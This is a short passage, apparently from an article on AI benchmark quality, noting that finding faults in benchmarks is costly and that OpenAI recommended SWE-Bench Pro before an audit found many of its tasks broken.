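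Better practice can remove some faults, but finding them still takes money and skill. OpenAI, for example, recommended SWE-Bench Pro before its own audit showed how many of the benchmark's tasks were broken.
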